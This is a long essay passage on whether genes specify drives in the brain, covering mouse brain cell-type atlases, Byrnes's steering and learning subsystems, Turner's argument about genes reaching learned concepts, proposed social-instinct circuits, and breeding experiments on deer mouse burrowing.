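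In December 2023 a network of research teams published ten papers that together mapped the whole adult mouse brain. Over six years, the teams studied 32 million cells and identified more than 5,300 cell types (Siegel, 2023, *High-resolution atlas charts neural neighborhoods for more than 5,300 cell types*). One team found about 5,200 clusters of similar cells, more than 5,000 of them neuronal (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*). The team sorted these clusters into about 300 broader groups, and most of the neuronal groups were each found mainly in one major brain region.

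In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) compared the number of cell types in different brain regions. For each region, they counted the types needed to account for 95 per cent of the places where they had detected cells, so that a few strays would not inflate the total. The midbrain, the top of the brainstem, had the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the rest of the brainstem.

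Researchers had not expected this. An earlier estimate, based on work on the retina, had suggested that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, which led much of the mapping, told The Scientist that her team had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex but found it very different (*A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*).

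Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain the pattern. They helped to produce the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. In the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus, they write, one area after another contains largely the same types, with modest local differences. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, most small structures have types of their own. Chen and Macosko also describe how the number of types, T, increases with the number of neurons, N, from smaller regions to larger ones:

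T ∝ Nᵏ.

In the learning subsystem k is less than 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. If k were 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only ten times as many types. In the steering subsystem they put k above 1. If k were 1.2, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have about 250 times as many types. That can hold only over a limited range of sizes, because the number of neurons per type falls as the region grows, and a region can't have more types than neurons.

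Their explanation is that extra neurons in the learning subsystem let the animal store more of what it learns, much as a larger artificial neural network can learn more without a new design. Extra neurons in the steering subsystem do new jobs. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. A circuit for vomiting needs different inputs and a different sequence. Chen and Macosko think this also explains how the human cortex could double in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about six million years. It could expand by adding more cells of existing types, without many new types.

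*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* appeared as a preprint in February 2026, before peer review, and no journal seems to have published it since. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, and they also thank Marblestone, so the paper is not an independent test of Byrnes's theory. The cell counts are better supported than this interpretation, since they come from atlases that several teams had already published in *Nature*.

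### From cell types to inherited drives

The counts of cell types are more secure than the inference from many cell types to many inherited drives. These atlases classify cells by which genes are active in them, which does not reveal what the cells compute. Two neurons might differ because one responds to a hormone and the other does not, or because they came from different parts of the embryo, and still do much the same job. The brainstem also keeps the heart and lungs working, so much of its variety may have little to do with what an animal wants. The retina gives some support to Chen and Macosko. It has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, and researchers have often found that a single type performs a specific computation, such as detecting upward motion. Nobody has shown this for most of the thousands of types in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

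The cortex may also start with useful content despite having few cell types. Shuvaev and colleagues' network could read digits because of how its connections were arranged, and evolution could in principle have arranged a few kinds of cortical cell just as precisely. The molecules that guided the arrangement might be gone from the adult brains that the atlases describe.

Experience may also influence the steering subsystem's cells. Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues (2025) report in *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* that sensory input affects how cell types in the hypothalamus develop. This does not show that the cells learn, since an eye also needs light to develop normally but does not learn from it. But a distinctive cell type in an adult isn't proof that genes alone produced it.

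### What happens when researchers stimulate these regions

Stimulating cells gives more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which activating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urgent need for air. For thirst, one group of cells turned the drive on and another suppressed it. Another experiment linked a group of dopamine neurons in the brainstem to the experience of social isolation. Marblestone adds that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has since identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and leads the mouse to seek company.

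These results fit an inherited reward function well, especially for thirst. It would be odd if a mouse had to learn to want water, and a small, identifiable group of cells in the same place in every mouse is what we would expect if genes specified the drive. Some of the other evidence is less direct. The study of air hunger, for instance, examined sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the lungs and other organs to the brainstem. The study identifies an input to the steering subsystem but doesn't show what the brainstem does with that input.

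The human cases are more striking, partly because patients can describe what they feel. Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Chen and Macosko cite reports of patients who felt despair, shame or déjà vu, or became extremely generous, when current passed through the midbrain or hypothalamus. A 1999 report describes an acute depression that began during high-frequency stimulation and soon ended. In a 2022 study, stimulating the hypothalamus produced complex negative emotions.

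Chen and Macosko take such cases as evidence that complex emotions have a basis in the steering subsystem. The cases show that activity there can be enough to produce these feelings in an adult. But current in the hypothalamus can spread to nearby nerve fibres and affect distant areas, including the cortex, and these patients had decades of experience of shame. The stimulation might have started an inherited reaction that they recognised as shame, or reached a network that learning had helped to build. It also bypassed whatever normally causes the feeling, so a person might inherit the capacity for shame and still have to learn what to be ashamed of.

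Chen and Macosko say that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are also innate drives in the steering subsystem. That may be true, but their cell counts can't establish it, because the atlases they rely on are of mice and a count of cell types doesn't show which drives the cells serve. The rodent evidence on isolation makes the claim more plausible for social bonding than for compassion.

### Drives that change without much learning

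An inherited drive can change during life. Sexual interest increases at puberty because the body develops and its hormones change. A teenager doesn't have to discover by trial and error that other people have become attractive, although experience affects whom she falls for. In reinforcement learning terms, her reward function has changed, and she then learns new value estimates based on it. Chen and Macosko mention body fat and social dominance as other triggers that change the strength of drives.

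Byrnes gives some examples of parts of the brain whose workings depend on the animal's history. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a male more aggressive after he has won several fights. Another, in rats, raises the usual appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and can correct them if prisms shift what the animal sees.

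Byrnes treats these as inherited rules with an adjustable setting. The fight circuit needs little more than a running tally of victories. It doesn't store what the opponents looked like or which tactics worked, and enlarging it to store more would be pointless. By contrast, a system that learns from scratch may adjust millions of values. Byrnes accepts that there could in principle be cases in between, but says that the real cases he has come across clearly belong to one kind or the other. Someone could reasonably call the change in the mouse a simple kind of learning, because it depends on experience of fighting, but the genome has already determined what winning will do to the mouse.

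The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that genetic influences on mate preferences and parenting appear only when people reach the relevant stage of life. He finds this hard to reconcile with shard theory, which he interprets as the view that genes set up a few crude reward systems before birth and people learn the rest from experience. Whether or not that interpretation is fair, his objection does not apply to Byrnes's account, because Byrnes expects the inherited reward function to change as people mature.

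### Does the cortex start from scratch?

Miller also objects to shard theorists' assumption that the cortex is "basically (locally) randomly initialized", meaning that the connections within any small patch start out more or less at random. Miller thinks brain scans refute this. Studies of twins and of people's DNA have found that genetic differences are associated with differences in the large nerve tracts that connect regions across the cortex. In a study of 39 cortical regions, genes mattered more than family upbringing for the pattern of connections between them. Genetic differences also affect the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, in different parts of the cortex.

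Byrnes agrees with nearly all of this and stresses the word "locally". He thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, as are the regional differences in its layers. These make each area likely to learn certain kinds of patterns, but it still has to learn them. Similarly, the designer of an image-recognition network decides which layers connect and that neighbouring pixels are processed together, but the network can't tell a cat from a lorry before training.

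Byrnes's reply succeeds against the evidence Miller gives. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they can show that a tract is heritable without showing whether the connections inside a small patch began at random. But the reply also means that learning from scratch rules out less than it seems to. Byrnes says the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts and still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts it has that many. An area that inherited the right inputs and a strong bias might learn to recognise faces in almost every child, and from outside it would look much like an inherited module.

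Byrnes's case for random local connections depends partly on how uniform the cortex is. Its areas differ in thickness and number of layers, but the simplest kind of cortex grades into the most elaborate. He argues that this would be strange if the areas ran unrelated procedures, since such procedures rarely have a series of useful intermediates between them. If every area runs variations of one method, yet adults use different areas for vision, language and planning, learning is the obvious explanation for the specialisation. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that learning could produce specialised areas from a uniform start. The areas might also start with different inherited settings.

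Byrnes has a more specific argument based on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex have them too. Byrnes thinks that each cell's inputs are a random selection of those nearby. If so, no inherited circuit could use a particular granule cell, because the genome could not specify in advance what that cell's activity would mean, and the cells that receive its signals would have to learn how to use them.

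The argument is strong if the connections are random. Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify so many connections, but a short rule can connect any number of cells. Better evidence comes from the fruit fly's learning centre, where the cells that mix signals are connected differently even in genetically identical flies. Byrnes says he is not sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.

Neuroscientists who dispute the hypothesis directly are hard to find, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Byrnes expects the modularists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker, to reject it, but they argue mainly from behaviour and evolution. Zador, like the neuroscientist Blake Richards and 31 co-authors in a 2019 paper, discusses innateness and learning for the brain as a whole, without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ.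 On the other side, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch, and the developmental researchers Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth.

Some neuroscientists hold an intermediate view. They think genes and early development give the brain a large repertoire of activity patterns before any sensory experience, and experience then attaches meanings to some of them. Byrnes sees no conflict with his own view, since a large random network will also contain many patterns, some of which happen to be useful. The two views differ only if the early patterns suit the animal's needs better than random patterns would.

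That is hard to test because the brain is active before birth. Its learning rules can work on signals it generates itself while its wiring is still growing, so there may be no moment when construction ends and learning begins. Byrnes counts learning in the womb as learning, so a useful response in a newborn's cortex would not necessarily refute him. If an infant's visual cortex had become sensitive to faces through this internal activity before the infant had seen one, Byrnes could say that the cortex had learned from scratch. But the sensitivity would also be innate in the sense that it developed without experience of faces.

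He accepts that the two can go together. In his hypothetical example, a bird is born knowing what a good song sounds like but not how to sing one. It tries out sounds until its brainstem registers a good song. Every bird of the species might end up with the same song, and people would naturally call it innate, even though each bird had learned to sing it.

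## Whether genes can attach drives to learned concepts

A young bird can judge its own song by ear, so an inherited circuit that recognises a good song only needs a connection to the hearing system. By contrast, the things that make a person think of dying can look and sound nothing alike, such as a doctor's letter, a late phone call and a skid on an icy road. Each activates a learned concept, which is a pattern of brain activity, acquired through experience, that stands for death. For genes to make people afraid of death as such, an inherited circuit would have to respond to that pattern.

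In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher and one of the two main developers of shard theory, argued that genes almost certainly can't build such a circuit. If he is right, genes can't directly make people value their families or resent cheats either, and these values must develop indirectly.

### The missing address

Turner's argument begins with artificial intelligence. Suppose that engineers want an AI to care about trees. They might plan to train it until it understands the world, and then reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. The trained network will probably contain something that stands for trees. But before training, the engineers don't know which of its units will represent trees, or how, so they can't write code in advance that finds the concept and reads off the number. Turner thinks the same difficulty arises in a child's brain:

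1. People acquire concepts such as death and family by learning.
2. Before a person has learned a concept, nobody could predict which neurons will represent it, or how.
3. An inherited circuit can respond to something only if it connects to neurons in a predictable place, which Turner calls a neural address.
4. So genes can't build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays quiet when she doesn't.

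The second premise draws on the view that connections within the cortex start out more or less at random. Turner adds that even the broad area people use for language varies from person to person. He thinks a random start is enough for his argument but not essential, since concepts might be hard to locate in advance for other reasons.

He had previously imagined that genes might detect and reward thoughts about helping a friend. He now abandoned that idea, along with the idea of inherited detectors for seeking power, cheating on a partner or believing that someone has higher status. He applied the same reasoning to biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it.

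The argument doesn't apply to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and produces reward. Turner also doesn't deny that genes influence every concept an adult has. Engineers similarly influence a trained network by choosing its learning method and data, without knowing where anything it learns will end up.

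Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true. Brains may overcome the problem in a way that engineers could copy, they may overcome it in a way that engineers couldn't copy, or genes may be unable to reach most of the interesting things people think about. More than one could be true, since genes might reach a few concepts and miss the rest. Turner believed the third. If so, people reliably come to care about dogs, food and family even though nothing in the genome locates those concepts. He thought this would be good news for AI, because engineers might be able to do something similar.

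### Could concepts have fixed places?

The argument would fail if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everyone. The first visual area of the cortex learns to detect edges, later areas learn shapes, and the concept of a person might reliably form in a particular spot beyond those. An inherited circuit could then connect to that spot.

Turner answered that functions are laid out very differently in the cortex of people born blind. In them, a circuit connected to the usual spot would reach a region with a different function, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. But blind people do care about others, so Turner inferred that the circuit either doesn't exist or matters too little to explain why anyone cares.

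He called this decisive, which overstates it. As one critic pointed out, a different layout doesn't show that the concept of a person has moved. Voices, touch and memories also contribute to that concept, and the neurons that combine them may lie well outside the visual areas. The evidence from blindness counts mainly against a circuit that depends on where in the brain visual processing develops.

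Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered the same idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He called it "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". He said genes can connect smell receptors to dopamine neurons, but no sensor detects social standing, so a large part of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He suggested that evolution might have specified a location in the cortex and made people care about whatever activated it. He then rejected the suggestion because when surgeons remove half of a child's brain, the usual regions all develop in the remaining half, which suggests that their locations aren't fixed.

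The surgical cases are better evidence than blindness because the original location is completely gone. But a circuit could still have acted in infancy, before the operation. Unlike Turner, Sutskever felt sure that social desires are "baked in", partly because even people with severe mental conditions tend to have them. That shows that people acquire these desires reliably, but an experience that all children share could also produce them.

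Turner at first put the chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people below 4 per cent. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the broader possibility that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. In late August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. It is hard to see why that criticism should matter here, because Lehrman's example was the pecking of chicks, which nobody thinks requires a learned concept.

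### Building a brain without scanning it

Turner wrote that the genome can't scan a brain to find the concept of death. In *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller replied that this argument misunderstands evolution, because the genome doesn't need to. A genetic variant builds a slightly different brain, and the variant spreads if that brain works better. Miller argued that genes don't scan a finished spine or retina either, and that no complex organ could have evolved if they had to.

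The commenter Charlie replied that Miller had treated Turner's claim about development as a claim about evolution. Natural selection can favour people who avoid dying, but Turner was asking what the selected genes do as each child's brain grows. For blinking, they build a brainstem circuit that works at birth. Babies aren't born with an abstract fear of death or a desire for dollar bills, so developing these must involve a lot of experience.

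Miller was not persuaded. He said that thousands of genes and regulatory elements interact to build a finger and nobody can follow all the steps, so scientists' failure to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death is no evidence that genes don't. This is a fair warning, but Turner's argument rested on more than a failure of imagination. Unlike building a finger, producing a fear of death would require genes to connect the fear to a concept whose position in the brain depends on what the child learns.

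Miller also pointed to adaptations that keep animals alive. Jumping spiders have extra backward-facing eyes that detect predators, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. He thought such features really do encode a fear of death. Turner accepted these examples but replied with a hypothetical one. Suppose frogs learn to recognise a deadly kind of undercurrent from the way events unfold, but nothing about it looks or feels distinctive. Selection might be unable to make frogs dread it from birth. At best, it could make them dislike some detectable condition that usually accompanies it. A biologist would see frogs well adapted to dozens of other dangers and would never notice the missing adaptation.

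Lists of successful adaptations therefore can't show how genes produce them. The frogs are invented, so they don't show that any real animal has such a gap. Turner wrote that he and Miller seemed to agree on most points. Miller was asking which dangers selection has made animals respond to, while Turner was asking what kind of circuit produces the response.

### Picking out a concept by examples

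Another critic proposed a way for genes to attach a drive to a concept without specifying its location in the brain. In his deliberately silly version, the genome stores ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, some mechanism presents the pictures and connects a drive to the neuron that responds most strongly. The genome would need only a few conditions, rather than real pictures, to distinguish the right concept from the others the brain has learned. Death, for instance, follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. This method would also work in blind people, because it selects a neuron by what it responds to, regardless of its position.

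Defenders of Turner's view doubted that such conditions would pick out the same concept in everyone, because cultures have such different ideas of death. The critic replied that these ideas only need to agree on what mattered to our ancestors. People who believe in ghosts still accept that the dead have much less influence on the world, and that a dead lion is no longer dangerous. Turner's better objection was that illness, unconsciousness and powerlessness are themselves learned concepts, so an inherited circuit would have to find them first.

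The two sides also disagreed about children. Adults often have to tell a child that death is bad, and that a dead grandparent is neither asleep nor travelling. One defender thought that if genes attached fear to the concept of death, children would become afraid as soon as they acquired it. The critic noted that small children endanger themselves without any apparent fear, as expected if the fear appears only once they have the concept. That behaviour fits both views. The need for adults to explain death counts somewhat against the critic's view, though a child who needs the explanation may not have fully acquired the concept yet.

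People might also fear death without a circuit specifically for it. A person who wants to see her friends again can work out that death would prevent it, just as she can work out that she wouldn't like her arm to turn into a balloon animal. Jacob Cannell, an advocate of the universal learning hypothesis, made a similar argument in his replies to Miller. He thinks people learn about death from others and are immediately terrified of it, because the dead can do nothing. On this account, genes make people want to keep their options open, and the fear of death follows from that. Cannell still expects genes to directly specify a few fears of common lethal dangers, such as heights.

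### Goals that the body already tracks

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner had started in the wrong place. Organisms without any neurons find food, avoid harm and reproduce, and a single fertilised cell reliably grows into an elephant. Evolution had therefore produced complicated control systems, with their own goals, long before the cortex evolved. The cortex then received signals from these older systems through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

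Kulveit thinks this solves most of the problem. Old circuits already measure and regulate hunger. A cortex that learns to predict hunger will form concepts of food, kitchens and empty cupboards. These are connected to hunger from the start because predicting it helped to form them, so no separate circuit is needed to find them afterwards. He gives the example of imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. The thought alone can set off the body's fear response, so a learned concept has evidently become connected to an old control system.

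Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, and he expected some of it to happen. But he asked how anyone knew that it extended to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to explain. Kulveit's example shows that a connection exists in an adult, but not how it formed. The theory is most convincing for states like hunger and cold, which the body measures whether or not the person understands them. Nobody has found a comparable bodily measure of whether one's friends are loyal, so something must first connect the friends' behaviour to a bodily state.

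### A crude detector that trains a better one

Cannell proposed a general way to make that connection, which he calls proxy matching. Genes build a simple circuit that responds to a rough proxy for something important. During an early period, the proxy is active mostly when the important thing is present, so the brain can use it to train a second circuit, which receives much richer learned information. The second circuit becomes more accurate than the first and gradually replaces it. A newly hatched chick, for example, will follow almost any large moving object, but later follows only the one it has learned.

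Cannell compared using a poor detector to train a better one to training a program to recognise cats when only a fifth of the pictures show cats and a crude detector supplies the labels. The program could learn the detector's mistakes. Cannell suspects that the brain avoids this because the cortex has already learned what kinds of things exist. The second circuit can then learn the natural category that best fits the labels, and reject a stuffed toy that the proxy would have accepted.

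Cannell extended the idea to more complicated emotions. He suggested that jealousy might develop in two steps. First, inherited circuits help attach attraction to a particular person. Then other inherited circuits, which respond to smiles, gaze, touch and tone of voice, work with that attraction to let the brain recognise when the desired person wants somebody else. For kinship, he proposed that the brain roughly estimates how closely related someone is from how much cortex it devotes to modelling them, since people usually know their relatives best. He offered no experiments that test these suggestions.

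Turner questioned whether proxy matching locates learned concepts reliably. Cannell said that it does only if early life is fairly normal, and that this explains the failures we observe. Turner also objected that the examples of imprinting all begin with something the senses can detect, so they were never inaccessible to the genome. This is true of the proxy but not of the circuit it trains, which responds to a learned concept that had no location in the brain when the genes specified the proxy.

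Another difficulty is that learned concepts change. Parents go on loving their daughter as she grows from a baby into a teenager. If the second circuit stopped learning when she was a few weeks old, it would soon fail to recognise her, so in cases like this it has to keep learning for years.

### Unlabelled concepts and an insult

Byrnes has made the most detailed attempt to explain how inherited drives respond to learned concepts, a difficulty he calls the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates it with an acquaintance named Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts him, even though understanding it depends on learned patterns for Rita, politics, grammar and the things people hint at, none of which comes with a label that the hypothalamus could use.

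Saying that genes connect the right neurons to the circuit that makes insults hurt doesn't explain how genes find those neurons. Saying that the brain learns the connection is also incomplete, because learning needs a signal that shows when the connection is right, and some circuit has to produce that signal. Byrnes admits that a critic could conclude that the problem has no solution and that the cortex therefore doesn't learn from scratch.

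All this assumes that people inherit a drive to be liked. Byrnes supports this mostly with everyday examples. Children want admiration very early, when it gains them nothing obvious. He would also be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. That example is not very persuasive, since someone who had learned that famous people's approval is valuable might feel the same way.

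Byrnes published his proposed solution in 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The latest paper version is a preprint from May 2026. The solution has four ingredients, and he is less confident about each one than the one before.

### Learning to fear spiders

The process starts with innate detectors in the steering subsystem. Byrnes thinks one of them responds to the sight of a skittering spider and makes a person jumpy. It detects simple shapes and movements, so a centipede may set it off while an odd-looking spider that keeps still does not. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes thinks these all activate the same signal in the steering subsystem, which in effect means that another person is present.

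A detector can't explain why someone also gets nervous when a friend says there is a spider behind her. For this Byrnes adds what he calls a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict an inherited reaction a fraction of a second ahead. He places most of these predictors in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum. Each has three connections:

- Its context is the wide range of learned activity that it receives, mainly from the cortex.
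- Its output is a prediction of one particular reaction, such as jumpiness.
- Its supervisor is a signal from the steering subsystem that reflects whether the reaction occurred.

The predictor compares its output with the supervisor and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. In the simplest rule of this kind,

change in a connection = learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × activity of that input.

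When a spider sets off the detector, the person becomes jumpy. If the predictor hadn't predicted the jumpiness, it strengthens its connections from whatever was active in the cortex at the time, including the concept of a spider. After a few encounters, the word "spider" can activate the predictor. The predictor's output goes back to the steering subsystem, which can make the person jumpy even though no spider has set off the detector.

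This is a good answer to Turner's third premise. The genome doesn't need to specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent spiders, because the predictor receives signals from many neurons and learns which ones matter. Only the supervisor and the output need predictable locations, and they have them because both connect to the steering subsystem. But the predictor learns to respond to anything that predicts jumpiness, which may include cobwebs and a corner of the basement, so it isn't the circuit Turner ruled out, which would respond only to thoughts of spiders.

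Byrnes calls the problem and the ingredients so far "rock-solid in my mind". But the predictors are part of his theory, and he hasn't identified the exact cells that would do this work.

The next ingredient is control over attention and learning rates, and Byrnes feels "pretty good" about it. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of her vision. If her predictor learned from whatever she was thinking at that moment, thoughts of Taylor Swift would start to make her jumpy. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem prevents this by turning her eyes and attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream. The predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees. Imagining a spider later can still make her nervous, but it doesn't change what the predictor has learned.

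### Reading other people's feelings

The steering subsystem has a crude spider detector to learn from, but no comparable detector for Rita's contempt. Byrnes therefore proposes that a person's own feelings provide a signal the steering subsystem can already interpret.

In his earlier version of the idea, someone who has been punched in the stomach has a predictor that makes her cringe when she expects another punch. Seeing a man punched activates some of the same learned patterns, so she cringes a little then too. But her own stomach is fine, so the cringe was a mistaken prediction, and a predictor that learns from its mistakes should gradually stop making it. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* similarly asked whether the brain would learn to disconnect the thought of someone else's pain from its own pain.

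The fourth ingredient is meant to prevent that. Byrnes thinks that when the steering subsystem registers another person, it withdraws attention from the signals of one's own body for a fraction of a second. Parts of the cortex that normally represent one's own feelings can then represent whatever feeling fits that person. The predictors that receive this activity learn only while one is attending to one's own body, so they stay accurate about one's own feelings and don't unlearn their response to other people's.

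Byrnes illustrates this with an employee whose boss, Zoe, is tyrannical. One of the employee's predictors of stress uses what she sees. It has learned that conversations with Zoe are stressful, so it becomes active when Zoe approaches. A second predictor uses the cortex's representation of feelings and has learned the seemingly useless fact that feeling stressed goes with being stressed. When the employee looks at Zoe and briefly stops attending to her own body, the second predictor becomes active if Zoe seems stressed. The steering subsystem then has separate signals for how the situation affects the employee and how Zoe appears to feel.

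Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though it is much less than ordinary empathy. It is quick and involuntary, and needn't involve imagining Zoe's point of view. It also applies only to feelings. If the employee works out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has no inherited response to saxophones. Byrnes infers that inherited social reactions can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe.

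### From compassion to wanting to be liked

Byrnes then uses these ingredients to build particular drives, which he calls "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". In the main one, the steering subsystem combines the signal that another person is present with a prediction of pleasure or displeasure. Together they indicate that the other person seems pleased or upset. A further signal runs from friend to enemy, and the level of physiological arousal reflects how much is at stake. As a rough summary,

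reward ≈ arousal × friend or enemy (+ or −) × the other person's apparent pleasure (+ or −).

A friend's pleasure is rewarding and her distress is unpleasant, which amounts to compassion. If the other person is an enemy, this reverses, and his distress becomes rewarding. Byrnes therefore calls this the compassion/spite circuit. He thinks someone becomes a friend partly by being present when good things happen, but he attributes most of the calculation of who counts as a friend to other circuits, which he hasn't described.

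The same circuit might explain why people want to be liked. People react strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls their name, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about them. If the circuit is most active then, it will mostly reward people when others are pleased with them. On this account, Rita's remark hurts because the listener's brain briefly represents her displeasure while her attention is on him.

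Compassion and the desire for admiration vary somewhat independently, which seems hard to explain if one circuit produces both. Byrnes suggests that their relative strength depends on when the circuit becomes active. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should develop a strong desire to be liked and less compassion. He guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers tend to be like this, but says he hasn't checked.

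### What would test the account

Questionnaires and measurements of arousal could test that guess, although Byrnes doesn't consider it a strong prediction. A more direct test would start with an innate detector, such as one for faces, and trace where its signals go. If Byrnes is right, signals from the detectors for faces and voices should lead to a common group of cells that is active when another person is present. His best guess is that these cells are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he expects within years, would make the search easier. If no common group were found, that would count against his version of the theory, but the broader idea of short-term predictors could still be right.

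There is some evidence that rats work to help each other. Byrnes cites an experiment by Márquez and colleagues in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and one by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped companions towards whom they were friendly. He acknowledges that both results could occur without his circuit. Rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats may simply find the squeak rewarding. He also couldn't find evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, so if they have the circuit at all, they may have only the compassionate half.

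In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes still describes the circuit's groups of neurons as hypothesised. He believes in transient simulations partly because he can't think of another way to build most social drives within his theory. That is a good reason to look for them, but it is weaker for anyone who doubts the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch.

### What "specify" means

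Much of the dispute with Turner was over what it means for genes to specify or encode something. Richard Ngo complained that people might disagree about whether a given method was roundabout or direct, and that he couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Turner or merely disliked his phrasing. Turner explained that genes directly specify a bias if they build the circuit that will respond in the relevant situations. He doesn't count the edge detectors in the visual cortex, which nearly everyone develops, because the brain acquires them by learning to see. Miller says that genes encode a fear if selection has shaped animals to respond to the danger, however that response develops.

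Another participant suggested replacing the word with a measurement. If the adult brain is a function of a genome and an environment,

brain = f(genome, environment),

one can ask how much information each input carries about some property of the brain, or which input one would more easily change to alter it. This is clearer, but the measure of information, like heritability, misses any genetic influence that is the same in everyone.

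Given Turner's definition, all sides agree that no baby is born with a concept of death and a fear already attached to it. They also accept that genes and a normal childhood together produce adults who fear death and love their families, and that inherited circuits influence which learned concepts come to matter. They disagree about how many of these circuits there are and how specific they are. Turner expects fairly simple circuits, while Byrnes expects dozens of drives with intricate rules.

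Turner accepts that genes could build a circuit that stores the face a baby sees most often and makes seeing it rewarding, but he wouldn't say that the circuit had located the concept of family. The circuit would attach an adopted girl to her new parents long before she knew what a family was, and it would work the same way if she had been born to them.

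## Breeding and gene-editing experiments on animal behaviour

The dispute over learned concepts is mostly about what genes could produce, but in animals researchers can test what they do produce. Researchers change the genes, keep the upbringing the same and observe how the animal behaves. Experiments on burrowing mice and courting flies give the strongest evidence that genes can specify a behaviour program.

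### How deer mice dig

The oldfield mouse lives in open country in the south-eastern United States. It digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and a second tunnel that climbs from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. Its close relative the deer mouse digs one short tunnel to a nest. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, found that wild oldfield burrows averaged 181 cm in total length. The mice dug less deeply in silty soil, but burrow length hardly changed from place to place.

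To see whether the mice needed experience to build their burrows, Weber and colleagues tested animals that had grown up in cages and never touched sand. They put each mouse in an enclosure with 700 kg of packed sand for two nights, then took a cast of the burrow. Each species dug its usual kind of burrow, and only the oldfield mice added escape tunnels.

The mice might still have learned some of their burrowing from their parents, so Metz, Bedford and colleagues (*Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, 2017) swapped pups between oldfield mice and deer mice. Eight of the 16 young oldfield mice raised by deer mice dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of the 53 raised by their own species. None of the deer mice raised by oldfield mice dug one.

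Oldfield mice also started burrowing earlier than deer mice. One dug a complete burrow at 17 days, a week before the usual age of weaning, while no deer mouse did so before 27 days. General vigour doesn't explain the difference, because young oldfield mice were smaller than deer mice of the same age and ran shorter distances on a wheel.

Fostering does not rule out that something in the womb affects how a mouse digs, but the crosses between the species make this unlikely. Weber and colleagues mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse, so the hybrid offspring developed inside a deer mouse. All 13 hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as their father's. One copy of the oldfield genes was evidently enough to produce this behaviour, a pattern geneticists call dominance.

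The researchers then mated the hybrids with deer mice to produce 272 backcross mice. For any one gene, a backcross mouse has an even chance of inheriting the oldfield version. If a trait requires the oldfield version of n separate genes, the share of mice that inherit all of them is

(1/2)ⁿ.

In the experiment, 46 per cent of the backcross mice dug an escape tunnel, close to the half expected if a single genetic locus controls the trait. About one in eight dug an entrance tunnel of full oldfield length, as expected if three independently inherited loci control length. The two traits were only weakly correlated, and some mice dug a long entrance tunnel without an escape tunnel or a short one with an escape tunnel.

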